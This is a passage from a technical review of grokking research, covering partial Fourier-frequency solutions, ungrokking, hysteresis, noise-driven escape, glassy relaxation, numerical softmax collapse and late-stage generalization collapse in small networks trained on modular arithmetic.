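In Tian's theory, a partial set fills up when the neurons, which at first learn separately, begin to interact. Neurons with similar activity push one another apart, and once the hidden layer has learned some of the frequencies, the gradient changes so that only the missing ones remain as maxima. For an odd modulus p, 2p − 2 neurons are enough to reproduce the complete table, or 224 when p = 113. Under both theories, a partial set is a stage on the way to a complete one, as long as there are still neurons available.

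The transformers of Nanda and colleagues stopped at three to five frequencies, which neither theory predicts. They probably stopped there because they were trained with cross-entropy loss and strong weight decay. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so once the margin is large, another frequency barely lowers the loss but adds weight that the decay penalizes. Both theories use squared-error loss, which requires a particular output that the network can produce only with all 56 frequencies.

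### When a partial set would be evidence of coexistence

The lever rule that follows from Rubin and colleagues' theory gives the share of neurons specialized at each frequency, not the number of frequencies. At equilibrium, every frequency should have the same share, so a network in which five frequencies each have many neurons and the other 51 have none is in a different state from this equilibrium.

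The predicted share can be turned into a prediction about dataset size. Because only the ratio of examples to noise, n/σ², matters in their theory, using fewer examples has the same effect as raising the noise. If mₓ denotes the dataset size at which the mixture begins and m₁ the size at which every neuron is specialized, the lever rule becomes

specialized share = (1/mₓ − 1/n) / (1/mₓ − 1/m₁).

With the settings of their modular example, the mixture begins at σ² = 0.236 and ends at 0.176, so m₁ is 1.34 times mₓ.

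| Dataset size relative to mₓ | Specialized share at each frequency |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 36% |
| 1.2 | 66% |
| 1.3 | 91% |
| 1.34 | 100% |

The width of this range depends on the doubtful prefactor in their calculation, and the theory ignores the difference between training and test pairs. The form of the rule is more reliable than the numbers. In a mixed phase, the share should be a straight line when plotted against 1/n. The weights of the specialized neurons should stay the same size along that line, just as the density of the liquid stays the same while the vessel grows. In a partly specialized phase, the size of the weights would change with n.

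An experimenter would therefore train networks to convergence at several dataset sizes and record each neuron's dominant frequency and its amplitude. The inverse participation ratio is not enough, since it doesn't measure amplitude or identify the frequency.

If the networks were acquiring features one after another, the number of frequencies would rise in whole steps, and at any moment the dormant neurons would form a group near zero that is easy to mistake for the unspecialized neurons of a mixed phase. A single histogram can't distinguish the two cases, and continuing the run for a short time may not either. In the example of Kunin and colleagues, the third feature could take up to 64 times as long to appear as the first, so a run that has been flat for ten times the duration of its first plateau may still acquire another feature. A rise in accuracy after a long plateau doesn't necessarily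 mean that the network has added a frequency, since Varma and colleagues suspect that it switches to a more efficient circuit at that point.

The available measurements don't match the lever rule, although they come from networks that generalized. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 433 of the 512 neurons fell into five frequency groups of quite unequal size. The average group had about 87 neurons, but the group for frequency 14 had 44. The number of frequencies also varied from three to five between runs with the same settings. Most neurons used a single frequency, whereas the mean-field calculation predicts that most would specialize at many. These transformers had a different architecture and optimizer from those in the theory, so the mismatch doesn't refute it, but the measurements don't support reading a partial set of frequencies as a mixed phase.

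A partial set could also be stable without being a mixture. If each additional frequency lowers the loss but makes the solution more complex, singular learning theory would predict that the favoured number of frequencies rises in steps as the dataset grows, much as the polygon network goes from a pentagon to a hexagon. In a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity, for trained one-layer networks by sampling the weights around a solution. If such estimates rose by a similar amount for each frequency a network has learned, the theory could predict the dataset size at which each frequency lowers the loss enough to outweigh its added complexity. A sweep over dataset sizes could then check whether the number of learned frequencies changes there.

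Counting a network's frequencies also requires the right Fourier transform. If researchers apply the transform suited to addition to a network that learned modular multiplication, the network appears to use all the frequencies and its neurons look unspecialized. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies a transform suited to multiplication and finds only a few frequencies, with neurons that fall into clear groups.

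## Longer training and different starting points

Measurements of neurons and frequencies describe a network at one moment. To test whether a half-generalizing state lasts, researchers can train the network for longer or begin from an opposite starting point, and Varma and colleagues tried both.

### A plateau of ten million epochs

Varma and colleagues describe one run trained on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table for addition modulo 113. Test accuracy rose to about 0.55 after 8 million epochs and stayed there for about 10 million more. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 1. If the run had stopped at 15 million epochs, the network would have looked stable and half-generalizing. Varma and colleagues picked this run by hand, so it doesn't show how long a plateau usually lasts. Other runs in the sweep also passed through one or more plateaus before generalizing fully.

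They speculate that gradient descent can find several generalizing circuits, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. During the plateau, the circuit found so far would be about as efficient as memorization, and a more efficient one would later replace it. The sudden drop in norm fits this account. If it is right, the plateau was a real balance between memorization and a generalizing circuit, but not the best state the network could reach.

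The handful of runs that were still semi-grokked when training ended may be the slowest ones. Suppose that a semi-grokked plateau has the same chance of ending in every epoch and lasts 10 million epochs on average. Then 5% of plateaus would outlast 30 million epochs. If 120 of the 200 runs had reached a plateau, about six would still be on it 30 million epochs later. The number that did reach one is unknown, so this explanation is only a possibility.

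The 1,532-pair run may also have been unfinished when it reached full accuracy. Its test loss rose again at about 32 million epochs, and Varma and colleagues do not know why.

### Ungrokking and the gap between starting points

In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues took networks trained on the complete table and continued training them on random subsets of seven sizes, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero, so the networks lost a rule that still answered every training pair correctly. Ordinary catastrophic forgetting happens when a network trains on new examples, but here the only change was the removal of examples. With fewer examples to fit, memorization needed a small enough parameter norm for weight decay to favour it.

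At intermediate training-set sizes, individual networks settled at middling accuracy. They reached about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network from a random start needed about 2,000. The 800 to 1,000 estimate is rough because only one of the seven sizes (about 955 pairs) falls in that range. Even so, a random start required at least twice as much data for the same accuracy.

At least one of the two groups was therefore not at equilibrium. In every run that Varma and colleagues checked, the network that started with the rule ended with a lower training loss than the one that started from random weights. The random-start networks had therefore missed a better solution, and their middling accuracy was probably not the equilibrium value. The grokked networks could also be out of equilibrium, if they kept a rule that is no longer the best solution for such a small subset. A full comparison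 would also include the penalty on the weights, since equilibrium depends on both the penalty and the training loss.

After ungrokking, test accuracy rose smoothly with dataset size, as did the logit ratio, whereas from random starts it varied irregularly. Varma and colleagues suggest that the generalizing circuit determines the output for a steadily growing number of inputs as the data increase. Some of the smoothness may come from averaging, because they plotted the ungrokking results for groups of runs with similar parameter norms. The individual networks that fell from 100% test accuracy and stopped at middling accuracy are still the study's best candidates for a stable intermediate state. The study has no neuron-level measurements of these networks, so they could contain two kinds of neuron, or every neuron could carry some of both solutions.

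The ungrokking sweep stopped at 1,494 pairs and the random-start sweep began at 1,500, so no single size allows a comparison of both groups over time to see whether the gap closes. The run on 1,532 pairs comes closest to such a test. It stayed well below full accuracy for ten million epochs and then reached it, as one would expect if its plateau was temporary.

Varma and colleagues also ungrokked networks on nine other tasks, continuing training for 100,000 steps on each. Test accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly 0%. The plateau on 1,532 pairs lasted 100 times as long, so intermediate accuracies on those tasks may not be final. For most tasks, the drop came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay strength, which supports Varma and colleagues' theory. The mean-field theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts that this dataset size shifts, because weaker weight decay increases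 the variance of the output weights and hence the effective interaction u. But their theory also assumes training noise and squared-error loss, which these runs lacked, so the disagreement doesn't refute it.

### Hysteresis in a network that one can solve

A gap between starting points is a form of hysteresis, which first-order transitions produce because the higher minimum can persist. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study a network simple enough to show this by calculation. It has three layers and no activation function, so it only multiplies its input by a matrix. The data contain two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If a feature has strength s and the network has learned it with strength m, its contribution to the loss is

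½(m − s)² + (3β/2) · m^(2/3)

where β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. Each of the three layers contributes a factor m^(1/3), and the penalty adds up their squares, which gives the power 2/3.

Near m = 0, the penalty rises infinitely steeply while the error falls only in proportion to m, so not learning the feature (m = 0) is a local minimum at every penalty strength. A second minimum, where the feature is learned, exists when β is below 3(s/4)^(4/3) and is the lower of the two when β is below (s/2)^(4/3). The table gives hand-calculated values for s = 0.8.

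| Penalty β | Strength m when learned | Barrier to learning the feature | Barrier to losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.0008 | 0.198 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Above 0.351 | Not learned | – | – |

If the penalty rises slowly from zero, the network keeps the feature until β = 0.351, although not learning it is better from 0.295 on. If the penalty then falls, the network doesn't relearn the feature at 0.295, and without noise it never relearns it, because some barrier remains at every β above zero. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the β at which the network lost each of the two features as 0.36 and 0.42, close to the calculated 0.351 and 0.411.

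With only two layers, the penalty grows in proportion to m, so the barrier disappears and the transition is continuous. Linear networks therefore need at least three layers for this kind of hysteresis. But activation functions can create a barrier with a single hidden layer, as in the cubic model of Rubin and colleagues.

Removing training pairs may affect a grokked network much as raising β does here. The network would keep the rule even below the dataset size at which the rule and memorization are equally good, while a network trained from a random start would find the rule only well above that size. That crossover size would then lie between the two thresholds that Varma and colleagues observed.

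A gap can also appear without a barrier. Near a continuous transition, a system relaxes slowly because it is pulled only weakly toward equilibrium, so a sweep that is too fast lags behind in both directions. A network that moves downhill all the way, but very slowly, lags in the same way. In both cases, the gap should shrink steadily as the runs get longer. With a high barrier, training ten times longer may hardly change the gap, and individual runs cross the barrier abruptly at scattered times. The long plateau on 1,532 pairs and its sudden end look more like a trapped network escaping than like steady relaxation.

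### Escape by noise

To trap networks deliberately, Ersoy and Wiesner trained them with a penalty just strong enough to erase one or both features, then weakened the penalty and continued training. They ran 50 seeds per experiment. Networks starting from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Networks that had lost the weaker feature abruptly regained it after about 5,500 epochs. Those that had lost both needed more than 7,000 epochs to regain the first and more than 10,000 to regain both.

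They attribute the escape to noise from mini-batches, the random subsets of the data used for each update. The noise acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size B. For a particle that random kicks drive over a barrier, the average waiting time τ then satisfies

ln τ = constant + (barrier × constant) · B / (learning rate).

The delay caused by a barrier grows steeply as the learning rate falls. If the barrier triples the waiting time at one learning rate, it multiplies it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at a tenth of that rate. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the waiting time at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005 and found that its logarithm was close to linear in the inverse of the learning rate (R² = 0.991). A delay inversely proportional to the learning rate would have given an R² of about 0.91 in the same fit, so their result favours escape over a barrier,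 though on only five points.

The slope of the line implies a barrier height of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that they calculate for the easiest path out. They attribute the difference to the shape of the landscape in the other 169 of the network's 170 weight directions. But in the standard formula, that shape multiplies the waiting time by a factor that doesn't depend on the noise, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A wrong estimate of the noise strength would change the slope.

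It's also unclear what penalty was used when the networks were trapped. The text gives β = 0.32, but a figure caption gives 0.03. According to the loss formula, a network that regained the feature at 0.32 would end at a higher loss than one that stayed trapped. At 0.03, learning the feature is clearly better, but the barrier is only about 0.00002. The experiment shows that a network's history can delay learning by a factor of several hundred, but it does not yet confirm that the calculated barrier causes the delay.

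Ersoy and Wiesner also reproduced a gap between training and test error. They took a network that had lost the weaker feature and trained it on only 25 examples with a much weaker penalty, 0.0025. Both errors stayed flat for about 1,500 epochs, with the test error higher, and then the test error fell sharply toward the training error. The stated batch size was 64, so if every batch contained all 25 examples, mini-batch noise could not have caused the drop. A linear network cannot memorize these noisy examples, so the delay arose without a memorizing solution. These experiments varied the penalty but not the number of examples, so they did not test the critical dataset size.

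Noise from mini-batches cannot have ended the plateau on 1,532 pairs, because Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every update. At zero noise, the formula above gives an infinite waiting time. Instability in the optimizer could have ended the plateau, or a more efficient circuit could have been growing slowly throughout. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that a network should generalize in up to as many stages as it has features, which would fit runs with several plateaus. In Kataria's sweep, however, grokking time scaled as the inverse square root of the learning rate, a much weaker dependence than escape over a barrier would suggest. Those runs had much more data, and a barrier may matter only near the critical dataset size.

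### Slow drift and glassy relaxation

Other theories explain the delay without a barrier. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that training with a small weight decay λ has two phases. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. Then, at times of order 1/λ, it drifts slowly toward smaller weights among solutions that fit equally well. If generalizing solutions have smaller weights, the network reaches them late, even though its weights keep changing throughout.

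Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, turn a similar picture into a formula for the average delay. They treat the memorizing solutions as a shell in weight space around a core of generalizing ones. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and batch size b, the number of steps from one to the other is approximately

(A/ηλ) · ln(ρ_M/ρ_G) + B/(bλ) + C/λ²

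where ρ_M and ρ_G are the typical weight norms at which the network enters the shell and the core, and A, B and C depend on the task. The leading term is the time that steady proportional shrinkage takes to get from one norm to the other. Halving the learning rate doubles it, whereas in Ersoy and Wiesner's theory the same change squares the factor by which the barrier slows the escape.

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 127 and on composing permutations of five objects, with ten runs per setting, and found the predicted trends. They fitted the task constants to the data, so these experiments test only the shape of the curves. The derivation requires a small learning rate and large batches. The formula gives the average time to reach the generalizing core and has no intermediate state where a network could settle, so it can describe a delay but not a plateau at 55% accuracy.

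Varma and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At those settings, weight decay alone would halve the weights roughly every 693 steps. The plateau on 1,532 pairs lasted about 14,000 times as long, so the gradient must have been counteracting the decay. Slow shrinkage by itself therefore doesn't explain the plateau.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) combines drift with an entropy barrier. The solutions that fit the training data form narrow ravines and wide valleys, and the network wanders among them at random until it finds a valley. A random walk needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance. If memorization takes 10³ steps and the path to the valley is about equally long, generalization takes 10⁶, as in the run by Power and colleagues, though this agreement depends on assuming equal path lengths. In this theory, the entropy of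 the starting region also falls linearly as the training set grows. That lowers the barrier and shortens the delay exponentially, which roughly matches the trend that Power and colleagues measured.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) dispute the entropy barrier. They compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass, and later generalization to the glass slowly settling into a more stable arrangement. Training loss corresponds to energy, and entropy measures how many weight settings have a given loss. According to the summary in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), generalizing states far outnumber memorizing ones, and the number of accessible states doesn't collapse anywhere between them. AdamW nevertheless keeps the network among the rarer memorizing states for a long time. Zhang, Shang and colleagues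 also introduce an optimizer, WanD, based on a physics method for sampling states across a wide range of energies. WanD removes the delay and finds generalizing solutions with large weights, so generalization doesn't strictly require shrinking the weights.

If the glass account is right, a half-generalizing network has not finished relaxing. But the missing bottleneck does not rule out a mixture of memorizing and generalizing neurons, because Zhang and colleagues count states of whole networks. If neurons switched to the rule one at a time, each crossing its own barrier, a network could pass through every intermediate proportion of the two without the count of whole-network states ever falling sharply.

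### Runs that rounding brings to a halt

A network can also stop improving because the computer rounds its numbers. The cross-entropy loss on a training example is

ln( 1 + Σ exp(z_wrong − z_right) )

where z_right is the logit of the correct answer and the sum runs over the wrong ones. As the network grows more confident, the exponentials shrink. A computer stores only a fixed number of digits, so adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the correct answer's logit. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) names this effect Softmax Collapse and shows that losing this part of the gradient is enough to prevent grokking.

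The fewer digits a number format stores, the sooner this happens. By hand calculation, the exponential for a single wrong answer is lost to rounding once its logit is about 5.5 below the correct one in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format), 16.6 below in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 below in 64-bit. Training therefore stops earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and on small enough datasets it stops before test accuracy has improved at all. Researchers also look for the critical dataset size among small datasets, so rounding could cause part of an apparent boundary between memorizing and generalizing runs.

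Weight decay limits the size of the logits but may not remove the problem. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares a standard and a corrected loss at 16, 32 and 64 bits, on transformers that learn addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. It reports that the results depend on precision, both in this task and on three other benchmarks, including addition modulo 113. Luo and colleagues, who trained in 32-bit arithmetic, also found that 16-bit precision can make grokking unstable.

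A complete halt of this kind is unlikely to explain the semi-grokked run that ended at 83%, because its training loss kept fluctuating, while a stalled network would have a loss of exactly zero. Continuing such a run from a saved checkpoint in 64-bit arithmetic would be a direct check. If accuracy then rose, rounding caused the plateau.

### Collapse long after grokking

Continued training can also make a network worse. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks on two standard grokking tasks for up to 10 million steps, using fixed training data. One was a three-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, with 64-bit arithmetic and no weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and fell to about 0.5 by 10 million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. With a weight decay of 0.01, test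 accuracy dipped only slightly and then held steady.

The other example was a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, much like the one Varma and colleagues used. Its test accuracy fell from an average of 0.97 to 0.68. The abstract describes both collapses as a return to chance, but chance for this task is below 0.01, so the transformer still generalized partially at the end.

Prakash and Martin analysed one transformer before grokking, at its peak and after its collapse, when its test accuracy was 0.13, 1.0 and 0.60 respectively. The same three frequencies were the strongest at all three checkpoints, but their share of the energy in the embedding rose from 28% to 89% and then fell to 12%. The part of the logits that follows the rule did not shrink, and the power at its strongest frequency was 48 times higher after the collapse than at the peak. The main frequencies were still present,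 so the drop in accuracy presumably came from interference by whatever had spread through the rest of the network's weights.

Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few extremely large weights. They randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, and look for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. They found none of these outliers, which they call correlation traps, before or during grokking. After the collapse, the transformer had about five per layer. This correlation across checkpoints does not show that the large weights caused the errors.

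This is not ungrokking, because the dataset never shrank. The digit network's collapse can't count as a move toward equilibrium either, because without weight decay nothing keeps the weights from growing, and an equilibrium distribution may not exist. The final transformer alone would look like a case of semi-grokking, with perfect training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, but earlier checkpoints would show that it had once answered every pair correctly.
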